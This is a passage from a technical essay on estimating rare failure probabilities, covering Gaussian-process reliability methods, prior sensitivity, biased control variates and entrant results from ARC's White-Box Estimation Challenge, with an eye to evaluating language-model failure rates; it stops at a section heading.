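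Li and colleagues tested the method on tsunamis caused by underwater landslides. Three properties of the landslide were uncertain, and a simulation took between 5 and 150 seconds depending on the resolution. For the same computing time, the method's errors in the wave's average energy and momentum were typically 10 to 100 times smaller than those of multilevel sampling, which uses the same corrections without Gaussian processes.

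The intervals were less reliable. Over 20 repetitions, they were too narrow with 1,200 or 6,000 seconds of computing time, and too wide with 12,000. An evaluator would most want this method when runs are scarce, which is when its intervals were too narrow. The test also concerned averages of smooth quantities, which are much easier to infer from a few runs than the probability of a rare failure.

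### Modelling the margin instead of the verdict

A failure verdict is 0 on almost every input and jumps to 1 on a few. A Gaussian process suits functions that change gradually, and it doesn't limit their values, so fitting one to verdicts can give a negative failure probability. Dang, Valdebenito and colleagues (2022), in *Structural reliability analysis*, instead model the failure margin, which engineers can usually get from a simulation. As before, a positive margin means failure.

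Let μ(x) and σ(x) be the posterior mean and standard deviation of the margin on input x. The probability that x fails, given the runs so far, is

π(x) = Φ(μ(x)/σ(x)),

and the expected failure probability is the average of π(x) over the input distribution. Computing this average takes many evaluations of the Gaussian process but no further runs.

The posterior variance of p is the average, over independent pairs of inputs x and x′, of

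Pr[x and x′ both fail] − π(x)π(x′).

This term is large when two inputs are both doubtful and would probably fail together. A thousand doubtful inputs that depend on the same unexplored feature therefore add much more uncertainty than a thousand unrelated ones. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) computes the uncertainty differently, by drawing 250 complete functions from the posterior, calculating the failure rate of each on ten million inputs, and measuring the spread of those rates.

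When failures are rare, the estimated failure probability can depend heavily on inputs far from any run, where the prior still determines π(x). Suppose 1% of inputs are this far from any run and the prior gives them a mean margin of −4. If the prior standard deviation is 1, these inputs add 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ to the expected failure probability. If it is 2, they add 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, about 700 times as much, and the runs provide no direct evidence for either figure.

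### Choosing the next run

The evaluator can use the current posterior to choose the next input to run. Renganathan and Booth's surrogate-guided importance sampling similarly uses a Gaussian process to build a proposal, but here the process also supplies the estimate. The estimate depends on whether the process predicts the sign of the margin correctly, so the most useful inputs are usually near the boundary between passing and failing, or in poorly explored regions.

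The probability of predicting the wrong sign for an input is Φ(−|μ|/σ). Consider three inputs:

| Input | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Chance of a wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | 0.1 | 16% |
| B | −3 | 2 | 6.7% |
| C | −3 | 0.3 | almost 0 |

A rule based only on this probability would run A. Dang and colleagues also account for how common each kind of input is. If inputs like B are three times as common as inputs like A, B contributes more to the expected error, so their method would run B.

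*mfEGRA* (Chaudhuri, Marques and Willcox, 2019) balances the same considerations differently. It uses the expected feasibility function, which favours inputs whose margin probably lies within 2σ of zero. This band widens with σ, so if two inputs are equally likely to have the wrong predicted sign, the less explored one scores higher. The method then runs either the full system or an approximation on the chosen input, whichever is expected to improve the model more per unit of compute. This used 24% to 48% less compute than running the full system alone.

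Choosing inputs this way can find failures that evenly spread runs would miss. Cole, Gramacy and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability*, tested this on a function of three inputs with six separate failure regions, which together covered about a thousandth of the input space. A Gaussian process fitted to 200 evenly spread runs often missed some of the regions. When fitted to 30 evenly spread runs and 170 chosen where its predictions of whether the system would fail were most uncertain, it correctly identified most of the failures.

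All these rules rely on the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates being accurate. If the kernel assumes that the margin changes more slowly than it really does, σ will be too small far from the runs. The search may then miss a failure region there, and the posterior will narrow around a failure probability that excludes it.

### Sixty runs for a failure rate of seven in a million

Dang and colleagues started each test with ten runs, then chose further inputs in batches. They compared their method with the active-learning module of UQLab, an engineering software package, at its default settings. The table shows results for three of their problems, with batches of five inputs. Each estimate is the average of ten repetitions, and the scatter is their standard deviation as a percentage of that average.

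| Problem | Reference rate | Dang and colleagues: runs | Estimate (scatter) | UQLab: runs | Estimate (scatter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two inputs | 3.09 × 10⁻⁵ | 47 | 3.07 × 10⁻⁵ (2.6%) | 36 | 1.64 × 10⁻⁵ (3.8%) |
| Four failure boundaries | 7.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 60 | 7.04 × 10⁻⁶ (2.2%) | 60 | 4.82 × 10⁻⁶ (80%) |
| Transmission tower | 6.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 44 | 6.32 × 10⁻⁴ (3.3%) | 197 | 2.27 × 10⁻³ (226%) |

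On the problem with four failure boundaries, plain sampling would need about 300 million runs to match the 2.2% scatter. Here, 60 well-placed runs are enough to trace where the margin crosses zero, because the margin is a simple function of two continuous inputs. The tower, by comparison, had nine uncertain inputs.

On the first problem, UQLab's estimates agreed closely with each other but averaged about half the true rate. The problem has four equally likely failure regions, so the software would produce this error if it usually found only two of them. Dang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the subset simulation UQLab uses to search the fitted model. Software of this kind can also do very well. *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021), from the group behind UQLab, reports that its recommended method was the most efficient on 24 of 27 problems in a blind contest. An evaluator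 who knew only the contest result would have had little reason to expect a twofold error.

Dang and colleagues did not test the coverage of their intervals. They checked whether the posterior distribution of p was roughly Gaussian, which would make an interval easy to state, and found that it was. But they generated the data for this check by treating failures on different inputs as independent. Sums of many independent terms tend to look Gaussian anyway, and the assumption removes the shared uncertainty that their variance formula is designed to capture. They report that the assumption did not affect the conclusion in numerical experiments.

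### An interval that holds if the model is right

Sorokin and Rao (2023), in *Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes*, derive an interval that does not need a Gaussian posterior for p. They estimate p as the share of inputs with a positive predicted margin. Let e be the expected share of inputs whose predicted margin has the wrong sign. The error in the estimate is at most the true share of such inputs, which by Markov's inequality has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20e. The estimate plus or minus 20e is therefore a 95% interval, provided the Gaussian process describes the system correctly.

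This is demanding for rare failures. If p is 10⁻⁵, an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁵ requires e to be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, which means that the Gaussian process's expected misclassification rate must be at most one in two million inputs.

In Sorokin and Rao's tests, the intervals contained the true rate whenever it was known, and the error was usually at most a tenth of what the interval allowed. But the failure rates ranged from 0.0074 to 0.5, and the systems were deterministic with at most six inputs. Sorokin and Rao caution that the results depend heavily on the choice of kernel and prior mean.

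### Fitting the kernel's scale to the runs

Evaluators rarely know the right kernel, so they usually fit some of its parameters to the runs. The simplest is an overall scale s, which multiplies the standard deviation everywhere. Its maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed errors most probable, is given by

s² = (f − g)ᵀC⁻¹(f − g)/n.

The stated uncertainty now depends on the results. If the function is rougher than the kernel assumes, the observed errors are larger or more irregular than expected, and s increases.

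Karvonen and colleagues analysed how well fitting the scale s protects against a wrong kernel when the function is observed without noise. They measured overconfidence by the ratio of the actual error to the stated standard deviation. For a common family of kernels, and runs that cover the input space evenly, fitting s keeps this ratio from growing faster than about √n, where n is the number of runs. Going from 100 to 10,000 runs could still make the overconfidence up to ten times worse. With a fixed s, the ratio can grow much faster. If the function is much smoother than the kernel assumes, the intervals become too wide instead.

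These are limits on growth as n increases, and they do not guarantee coverage for any particular number of runs. The analysis also leaves out the kernel's other parameters, such as the distance over which errors remain similar, although evaluators usually fit those too.

When failures are rare, fitting the scale can even shrink the interval to a single point. Suppose an evaluator models the verdicts directly with a prior mean of zero and sees no failures. Every error f − g is then zero, so s is zero and the interval shrinks to zero. The textbook interval for plain sampling does the same. More generally, if g matches the verdict on every run, the interval shrinks to E[g].

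Modelling the margin avoids this collapse, because margins vary even when no run fails. But the fitted scale describes how margins vary on the inputs that were run, and gives little information about a rare kind of input on which the system behaves differently, such as the forged news from 2032 in Hilton's example.

### Prompts are not points in a small space

Applying these methods to a language model raises several difficulties. One is the number of dimensions. Li and colleagues prove an error bound that, for a standard type of kernel (the Matérn family), shrinks as

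n^−(1/2 + ν/d),

where d is the number of input dimensions and ν describes the smoothness that the kernel assumes. With ν = 2.5, cutting the error tenfold takes about 5.6 times as many runs in 3 dimensions, 40 times as many in 20, and 96 times as many in 512, the size of the activation vectors in Wu and Hilton's small transformers. Plain sampling takes 100 times as many in any number of dimensions. The bound also assumes that the runs cover the space evenly, which is impossible in 512 dimensions, and that the function is continuous, which a verdict is not.

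Engineering methods reach their limits much earlier. Dang and colleagues say that the importance sampling they use to average over inputs is unsuitable above about 20 dimensions. Computing time also grows as n³, where n is the number of runs. For 100,000 runs, the matrix C has ten billion entries, and inverting it takes on the order of 10¹⁵ operations.

The kernel also has to measure how similar two prompts are. Similar wording is a poor guide, because the harm rates that Angell and colleagues estimated could differ by many orders of magnitude between a request and its paraphrase. If the kernel treated the two as near neighbours, a low harm rate for the request would lead to a confident prediction that the paraphrase was safe, but if it treated them as unrelated, each run would provide almost no information about other prompts.

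An evaluator could instead apply the Gaussian process to a few summary scores, such as the output of a harm probe on the activations. This reduces the number of dimensions, but prompts with the same scores can have different failure rates. The evaluator would have to model that variation as noise, along with the randomness of sampled answers. Sorokin and Rao list noisy systems as future work.

Some failure tests return only a yes or no. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) fits a Gaussian process to these results through a logit transform, which keeps the predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. The transform cannot recover how close each test came to failing. A margin that rises from −5 to −1 between two tests shows which direction leads toward failure, but a yes-or-no test would record both results only as passes.

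When the kernel is doubtful, it is safer to use the Gaussian process only to guide sampling. *CAMERA* (Renganathan, Rao and Navon, 2022) fits a Gaussian process to simulations of varying accuracy and uses it to build a proposal for importance sampling. If the proposal can sample every possible failure and the final estimate uses fresh runs, a poor kernel adds variance but no bias.

### A confident prior and 100,000 runs

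The effect of a wrong prior is easiest to see without a Gaussian process. Suppose a structural approximation estimates the failure probability p as 10⁻⁷, and the evaluator uses a Gamma(1, 10⁷) prior on p. A Gamma distribution with shape a and rate b has mean a/b, so the prior mean is 10⁻⁷. When failures are rare, observing k failures in n runs updates a Gamma(a, b) prior to Gamma(a + k, b + n).

The true failure probability is 10⁻⁵, and the evaluator makes 100,000 runs. If none fails, the posterior is Gamma(1, 1.01 × 10⁷), with a 95% upper limit of 3.0 × 10⁻⁷. If one fails, the limit is 4.7 × 10⁻⁷. Both limits are far below the true probability. The limit would reach 10⁻⁵ only after 85 failures, but the expected number is one, so in practice the interval never contains the true value.

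The prior has this effect because it carries as much weight as ten million failure-free runs, a hundred times the number the evaluator made. It assigns a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, to rates of 10⁻⁵ or more. Choosing a Gamma distribution with shape 1 therefore implies a degree of trust in the structural approximation that few evaluators would claim to have.

An evaluator can detect the conflict from the runs. Under this prior, the chance of seeing any failure in 100,000 runs is 1%, and the chance of seeing two or more is 0.01%. At the true rate, these chances are 63% and 26%. An evaluator who sees a failure should therefore question the prior before reporting a limit of 4.7 × 10⁻⁷. In the 37% of repetitions without a failure, the evaluator gets no such warning.

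A more cautious evaluator might express the uncertainty in orders of magnitude. Suppose log₁₀ p has a Gaussian prior with mean −7 and standard deviation 2. The prior median is still 10⁻⁷, but p now has a 16% chance of being 10⁻⁵ or more. The table compares the 95% upper limits with those from a uniform prior on p, which doesn't use the approximation.

| Prior | No failures | One failure | Coverage when p = 10⁻⁵ |
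|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(1, 10⁷) | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | almost 0% |
| Gaussian on log₁₀ p | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 63% |
| Uniform on p | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |

With the wider prior, the limit is still below the true rate unless the sample contains at least one failure. This is consistent with the 95% label, which refers to average coverage over systems whose true rates follow the prior. Coverage for any one system can be much higher or lower.

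Widening the prior further would not help when no run fails. With a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, the limit falls to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, because the prior puts more weight on extremely small rates as well as on large ones. Observing 100,000 successful runs rules out the large rates but cannot distinguish 10⁻⁷ from 10⁻¹², so the limit still depends on how the prior divides its weight among rates too small for the runs to measure.

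## What a biased approximation does to the combined estimate

A prior is one way to decide how far to trust a structural approximation, but an evaluator seldom finds out whether the trust was justified. In 2026, entrants in the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest ARC ran with the machine-learning contest platform AIcrowd, faced a similar decision on networks whose correct answers the organisers had measured. They had to estimate the average activations of random networks rather than the probability of a rare failure. But many of them corrected their runs with an approximation they knew to be biased, and their write-ups report how much error the bias caused.

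### Task, budget and score

As AIcrowd describes the task, an entry receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer over standard Gaussian inputs. The organisers got their reference answers by running each network on a very large number of inputs (a billion per network in Phase 2). AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) gives the settings for the two phases:

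| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Budget per network, in arithmetic operations | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Plain runs the budget would buy | about 65,000 | about 65,000 |

The last row follows from the network's size. Each layer of width n takes about 2n² operations, so one run takes about 4.2 million operations in Phase 1 and 34 million in Phase 2.

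An entry's score on a network is its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget it used, or by 0.1 if it used less than a tenth. Lower scores are better. Plain sampling gets the same score whenever it uses at least a tenth of the budget, because doubling the runs halves the mean squared error and doubles the compute. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports that plain sampling's reference score in Phase 1 was 6.47 × 10⁻⁷. The entry it describes scored 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ by replacing random inputs with a fixed set of evenly spread directions.

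### A control variate with the wrong centre

A control variate leaves the estimate unbiased if the evaluator knows the approximation's true average or measures it on extra inputs. Several entrants used a version of this method inside the network, where the true averages are unknown. If a batch of random inputs pushes the average activations at layer 22 too high, it has probably distorted the averages at layer 32 as well. To correct for this, the entrant calculates the layer 22 average from the weights by cumulant propagation and compares it with the sampled average. The entrant then carries the difference forward through the remaining layers and subtracts part of it from the final estimate. Cumulant propagation is only approximate, and any error in the calculated average enters the final estimate.

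Liston, in *Bias–Variance Tradeoff Across Control Layers*, works out the effect. Let e be the sampling error at the output before any correction. Let u be the sampling error at the intermediate layer, carried forward to the output, and let b be the error of the analytic centre, carried forward in the same way. The entrant sees only the difference u − b. Subtracting a fraction γ of it leaves an error of

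e − γu + γb.

Over many fresh batches, e and u average to zero while b stays the same, so the products of b with e and u also average to zero. Squaring the error and averaging therefore gives

MSE(γ) = V_out − 2γS + γ²(V_ctrl + B).

V_out is the average of e², S is the average of e times u, V_ctrl is the average of u², and B is b². (The last layer has many outputs, so each term is also an average over them.) The error is smallest at

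γ* = S / (V_ctrl + B).

With no bias, B is zero and γ* is the usual control-variate weight. Substituting γ* back into the formula shows that the correction removes a share

ρ² / (1 + B/V_ctrl)

of the error, where ρ is the correlation between e and u. If the squared bias is as large as the control's own variance, the gain is half what it would be with an exact centre. Even this requires the evaluator to halve the strength of the correction. At the usual weight S/V_ctrl, the gain disappears completely when B equals V_ctrl, and with any larger bias the corrected estimate is worse than the uncorrected one.

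More runs make a biased centre less useful, because V_out, S and V_ctrl all shrink in proportion to the number of runs and B does not. Suppose ρ² is 0.49 and B equals V_ctrl. The best correction then removes 24.5% of the error. With four times as many runs, the best correction removes only 9.8%, and an evaluator who kept the correction strength from the smaller sample would have 12% more error than with no correction.

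### Later layers carry more signal and more bias

Moving the control closer to the output strengthens its correlation with the final error, because less of the network lies between the control and the output, but it also gives the analytic approximation more layers in which to accumulate error. To separate these effects, Liston tested each control layer twice on 30 networks, once with the analytic centre and once with a nearly exact centre that a contest entry could not have obtained. Without any control, the mean squared error was 1.93 × 10⁻⁶.

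| Control layer | Error removed, analytic centre | Error removed, nearly exact centre |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 7.4% | 18.8% |
| 18 | 4.3% | 29.5% |
| 24 | 1.7% | 45.2% |

Controls from later layers worked better when the centre was accurate, but worse with the analytic centre. The sampled activations at layer 24 contained enough information to remove nearly half of the error, but the error in the analytic centre eliminated almost all of that gain.

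Liston therefore trained a small recurrent network, with about 52,000 parameters, to predict the error of the analytic centre. Liston trained it on thousands of other random networks, using nearly correct averages from high-sample runs. The final entry used the corrected centre at layer 22 with a strength of 0.6. Layer 24 gave too little extra accuracy for the compute it took.

In a later test on 20 networks, Liston varied the strength with and without the learned correction. Since the error is linear in γ, the measured mean squared error on a fixed set of runs is a quadratic in γ, and three tested strengths are enough to determine the whole curve. (For the learned correction, the curves drawn through Liston's three nonzero strengths also reproduce the error measured with no control, to four digits.) Their lowest points are as follows:

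| Centre at layer 22 | Runs | Best strength | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic | 30,000 | 0.09 | 8% |
| Analytic | 60,000 | 0.05 | 4% |
| Analytic plus learned correction | 30,000 | 0.51 | 24% |
| Analytic plus learned correction | 60,000 | 0.34 | 20% |

The best strength for the control fell when the number of runs doubled, as the formula predicts. For the analytic centre, V_ctrl + B fell only from about 53 × 10⁻⁷ to 49 × 10⁻⁷. This sum would have halved if it had been mostly variance, so it must have been mostly bias. The learned correction cut the sum to about a tenth of its size, so the entrant could apply the control much more strongly.

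### A correction learned from the same batch

The learned correction also weakened the control. Five of its 16 inputs for each neuron are statistics of the same batch of runs whose error the control is meant to remove. Liston left out the most dangerous statistic, the gap between the sampled and analytic averages, because a model could copy it. That would make u − b zero, leaving nothing to subtract. But the batch's variances and higher cumulants also reflect some of its sampling error, and this affected the model's output.

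To measure this, Liston ran 48 networks with eight independent batches each. The learned correction varied from batch to batch, and this variation had a correlation of 0.885 with the sampling noise at layer 22. The control could explain 66.9% of the variance of the output noise before the learned correction, but only 42.5% after it. Averaging the correction over the batches, which preserves its systematic part and removes most of its response to any one batch, lowered the mean squared error by a further 22.6%. An entry could not do this within the budget, because each estimate would need several batches.

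The damage here was mild compared with the poker example, where fitting the control to the hands it corrected made every player appear to win. The learned correction still improved the estimate, because the benefit of removing bias outweighed the loss of useful signal. An evaluator could avoid this loss by computing the correction from the weights alone, or by taking its inputs from a separate batch of runs, as in cross-fitting. A separate batch would leave fewer runs for the main estimate, so it would help only if the recovered signal improved the estimate more than those runs would have.

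In *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Team Puffi placed the control much earlier, at layer 9, where the analytic centre was still accurate. Their entry ran the network on 66,048 fixed, evenly spread directions, so the error they were correcting came from using a finite set of directions, not from random sampling. They regressed the final activations on those at layer 9 to estimate how a deviation there affects the output, then subtracted 75% of the predicted effect.

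On 50 networks, the correction reduced the mean squared error by 17.6%, from 3.11 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.56 × 10⁻⁷ (95% interval 7.8% to 26.3%). The interval describes how much the average gain would vary with a different draw of networks. The correction improved the estimate on 34 networks and made it worse on the other 16. Team Puffi had already used these 50 networks during development, so the gain on new ones could be smaller.

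### Blending two complete estimates

Moving the control all the way to the last layer turns it into a weighted average. The entrant subtracts a fraction w of the difference between the sampled and analytic answers, which leaves

w × (analytic answer) + (1 − w) × (sampled answer).

Let a and s be the mean squared errors of the analytic and sampled answers, and let k be the average product of their errors. The blend has a mean squared error of w²a + (1 − w)²s + 2w(1 − w)k, which is smallest at

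w* = (s − k) / (a + s − 2k).

If the errors are unrelated, k is zero and each answer's weight is inversely proportional to its mean squared error. This agrees with the formula for γ*, because at the last layer e and u are the same error and B equals a.

*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) tested a blend of analytic and sampled estimates on 100 Phase 2 networks. The analytic estimate came from covariance propagation. The sampled estimate used about 4,000 runs, with inputs paired with their negatives and adjusted to have exactly the right mean and covariance. Sampling had 2.65 times the mean squared error of the analytic method, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.038. A correlation this low is roughly what one would expect, because the analytic error is fixed for each network while the sampling error changes sign from batch to batch.

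Setting a = 1 and s = 2.65 gives k = 0.038 × √2.65 = 0.062, so w* = 0.734. The entry had fixed its weights in advance at 0.75 for the analytic answer and 0.25 for the sampled one. Its mean squared error was 24.8% lower than the analytic method's, within about 0.1% of the best possible blend. Choosing the best weight for each network separately, which would require knowing the answers, would have improved the result by only another 1.7%.

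Adding a much worse estimate can therefore help if its errors are different enough. With these two error sizes, some blend beats the analytic answer alone whenever the correlation between the errors is below 0.61 (the square root of a/s). The gain on the first eight networks was 32%, so a small trial overstated the benefit even in a contest with known answers.

A fixed weight becomes harmful if the evaluator later makes more runs. At w = 0.75, the blend's mean squared error can never fall below 0.75², or 56%, of the analytic method's, and beyond roughly 18,000 runs, sampling alone would be more accurate. About three quarters of the blend's mean squared error comes from the analytic part, which is the same in every batch, so only about 22% would show up as variation if the evaluator repeated the whole estimate with fresh runs. The scatter between repeats would therefore be less than half the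 size of the typical error.

### Dividing the budget between analysis and runs

Analysis also uses compute that could have gone into runs. Liston models the trade-off as follows. Suppose the analysis takes as much compute as A runs, v is the variance per run after the correction, and F is the squared bias that remains in the final estimate. With N runs, the contest score is proportional to

(v/N + F) × (A + N) = v + FA + vA/N + FN.

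Only the last two terms depend on N. The first of them falls as more runs share the fixed compute of the analysis, and the second grows as the entrant pays for runs that cannot reduce the bias. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

N* = √(vA/F).

For example, take v = 0.01, F = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and A = 2,500, values of the same order as those in the contest. The best number of runs is 10,000, which gives a mean squared error of 1.25 × 10⁻⁶. With 40,000 runs the error falls to 5 × 10⁻⁷, but the score is 36% worse because compute more than triples.

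An evaluator who cares only about accuracy would continue past N*, since more runs still reduce the error. But at 40,000 runs, bias already accounts for half of the remaining error, and no number of runs can bring the mean squared error below 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. To get below that, the evaluator has to improve the approximation or reduce its weight. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey of the entrants' write-ups, reports an extreme case in which one participant refitted a combined method for 64 times the budget and the best weight on the analytic part was exactly zero.

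Liston's development record shows the same competition for compute. A more faithful analytic centre at layer 8 reduced the mean squared error by 29.5% but raised compute from 32% to 52% of the budget, so the score got 17% worse and Liston reversed the change. Liston later cut the number of runs until the entry used about a tenth of the budget, which increased the error but improved the score by 24%. These choices depend on the contest's scoring rule, particularly the floor at 10%. An evaluator with a fixed budget and no reward for using less of it would choose differently.

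### Sampling led in Phase 1, analysis in Phase 2

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said it strongly expected the best possible algorithm to be mechanistic, with no sampling at all. However, AIcrowd reported that the best-performing methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. Liston started with a fully analytic method and improved the score by 38% just by replacing its final answer with the average of 6,144 runs. Team Puffi entered both a mechanistic method and a hybrid. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* reports that the mechanistic method scored about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, 18 times worse than the hybrid's 9.1 × 10⁻⁸.

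However, Phase 1 used networks on which such methods were already likely to perform poorly. ARC acknowledged in its announcement that its methods break down as depth grows, and its opening round used only eight layers. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error scales as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is depth, n is width and K is the order of propagation. The ratio L/n was 1/32 in the opening round, 1/8 in Phase 1 and 1/64 in Phase 2, so under the conjecture the error of third-order propagation would be about 500 times smaller in Phase 2 than in Phase 1.

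jamesrahenry tested where the balance shifts by comparing a basic analytic method with plain sampling at equal compute, over five widths and seven depths. The depth at which sampling caught up was below 24 layers at width 64 and at least 48 layers at width 1,024. At the Phase 1 setting, the two were level, with a median error ratio of 1.04 and a 95% interval of 0.75 to 1.38. Entrants then improved sampling more than they improved analysis. Another participant's experiment suggests that the limit lay in tracking too little information. Even a method supplied with the exact means and covariances at every layer would have scored only about 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, roughly fifth on the public board at the time.

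The leading score on that board was 1.845 × 10⁻⁸, about 35 times better than plain sampling, after a final rescoring removed two entries with far lower errors. The entry's author had not published the method when jamesrahenry completed the survey in August 2026, so the score is not clear evidence for either side.

AIcrowd made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to help methods like cumulant propagation, and the ranking reversed. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes an analytic method that scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ and was about tenth of 139 on the public board on 10 September. Plain sampling scored about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, more than 200 times worse. The fixed blend scored 3.0 × 10⁻⁷, which was a 24.8% gain over the basic analytic method but still more than 50 times worse than 504aldo's method. Tracking third-order cumulants and part of the fourth improved the estimate far more than adding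 runs to a weak approximation.

504aldo also tried adding runs to the better analytic method and abandoned the idea. A control variate needed to reduce the sampling variance by a factor of 33 to 300 to be worthwhile, and the best achievable factor was 1.5. The blending formula leads to the same conclusion. The analytic method's mean squared error was 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, while that of plain sampling with the entire budget would be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The best weight on the runs would therefore be 1.7%, which would reduce the mean squared error by only 1.7%.

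Entries closed on 17 October 2026. All the scores here come from public boards or the entrants' own tests. The prizes depend on a re-run on networks that no entrant has seen, and a participant said the winners would be announced on 15 November. The re-run matters because some leading methods use fitted constants, which may suit the public networks better than new ones. For example, 504aldo's entry uses a table of 16 coefficients fitted on eight public networks.

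The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) offer separate prizes for methods that improve the understanding of white-box estimation. They give less credit to heavy sampling, fine-tuned constants and careful performance optimisation, even though all of these can win on score.

ARC has since become more cautious about judging a mechanistic method by whether it beats sampling. It had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator could always beat plain sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. In December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported a counterexample, found by an internal OpenAI model, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires an estimator only to do as well as sampling. Hilton and colleagues also point out that quasi-Monte Carlo methods,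 which use evenly spread inputs, often beat plain sampling by that factor without being mechanistic. Several strong Phase 1 entries relied on such inputs, so their scores are weak evidence that analysing weights works.

### From average activations to rare failures

The formula for a biased centre also applies to a failure probability. In the running example, with 100,000 runs and the correct firing rate for the flag, the control variate removes 8% of the variance. Suppose the evaluator instead uses a formula that gives twice the true firing rate. B is then ten times V_ctrl. At the usual weight of 0.09, the correction adds 9 × 10⁻⁶ to the average estimate, nearly doubling it, and the mean squared error is 73% higher than with no correction. At the best weight, the correction would remove only 0.7% of the mean squared error.

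An evaluator whose flag takes little compute to run can remove the bias by measuring the flag's firing rate on extra inputs. The contest's entrants had to calculate their average instead, because measuring it at layer 22 of a 32-layer network takes more than two thirds of the compute of a full run.

Accuracy on averages is also a poor guide to accuracy in a tail, because tail probabilities depend on skew and higher cumulants that barely affect the mean. ARC hopes to use the structure that training adds to a model to estimate its probability of catastrophic failure without any sampled failures. The contest did not test this because its networks were untrained.

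The contest used mean squared error to choose strengths and weights, which causes another problem when failures are rare. Suppose the true failure probability p is 10⁻⁵, and the evaluator blends the observed failure fraction from 100,000 runs with an approximation's estimate of p. The table gives the weight that minimises the mean squared error, and the remaining error as a share of the error from plain sampling.

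| Approximation's estimate of p | Best weight on it | Mean squared error left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.80 | 20% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.00 | 0% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 99% |

An approximation that always returns zero halves every estimate, so the average estimate is half the true failure probability. The error also appears to halve, so an evaluator who chose the weight by apparent error would be rewarded for understating the risk.

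The best weight also depends on the approximation's bias. The contest's entrants could measure this bias because they could generate as many random networks as they liked and find nearly exact answers by brute force. Liston fitted a correction using 320,000 runs for each training network, and could then apply it to new networks from the same distribution. An evaluator of a deployed model has no collection of similar models with known failure rates.

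The evaluator's own runs are too few to measure the approximation's bias precisely. If 100,000 runs are expected to produce one failure, the evaluator can usually rule out an approximation that is ten times the true probability, because it predicts ten failures. But the evaluator cannot reliably distinguish an exact approximation from one that is twice the true probability, even though the combined estimate should give full weight to the exact one and only half weight to the other. Bias measured on more common failures is not a reliable guide either, because the bias can grow as failures become rarer, as it did for quadratic logit decomposition.

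## Reporting an interval and testing whether it can be trusted

An evaluator with too few runs to detect an approximation's bias can honestly report either of two intervals. The first allows for any error the approximation might make, and is usually wide when failures are rare. The second is narrower but assumes the approximation is right, so the evaluator also needs to give evidence for that assumption.

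### Upper limits from the same 100,000 runs

In the most common outcome of the running example's stratified estimate, the evaluator sees 900 failures in 10,000 runs on flagged inputs and none in 90,000 runs on unflagged inputs. The estimate is then 9.0 × 10⁻⁶, below the true rate of 10⁻⁵. For safety, the interval's upper limit usually matters most.

The simplest limit uses the normal approximation. Kim and colleagues, for example, calculate the standard deviation of the weighted verdicts, divide it by √n, and add and subtract a multiple of the result. This works if the sample contains many failures of every kind that contributes much to the variance. Here, nearly all the variance comes from unflagged failures, and the sample contains none of them. The upper limit is 9.5 × 10⁻⁶, below the true rate. Over many repetitions, the limit reaches the true rate only about 12% of the time.

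The bootstrap replaces the normal approximation with resampling. The evaluator draws n runs with replacement from the n observed runs, recalculates the estimate, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the 95th percentile of the results as the upper limit. Dorman and colleagues built 96% intervals this way by resampling whole simulation chains. For plain counts they used the Wilson interval, which has a nonzero width even when the count is zero.

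The bootstrap handles skewed distributions better, but it can't draw a failure that isn't in the sample. In the example, every resample has zero unflagged failures, so the limit is again 9.5 × 10⁻⁶. A single unflagged failure would have raised it to about 4.2 × 10⁻⁵, because some resamples would include that failure three times.

Exact limits avoid this problem. All runs within a group have the same weight, so the number of failures in each group follows a binomial distribution. A group's exact upper limit is the highest failure rate at which the probability of seeing as few failures as observed, or fewer, is at least a chosen value. The evaluator then multiplies each group's limit by the group's share of inputs and adds the two results, as in the stratified estimate.

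For the total to hold with 95% confidence, the error allowances of the two limits must add up to 5%. Dividing the 5% equally gives a total of 5.1 × 10⁻⁵. Giving the flagged group 0.5% and the unflagged group 4.5% lowers the total to 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, because the flagged group's limit rises only slightly with the smaller allowance. This limit is valid however many failures the flag misses, as long as the evaluator knows the flag's firing rate accurately.

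### A bound that uses the largest possible weight

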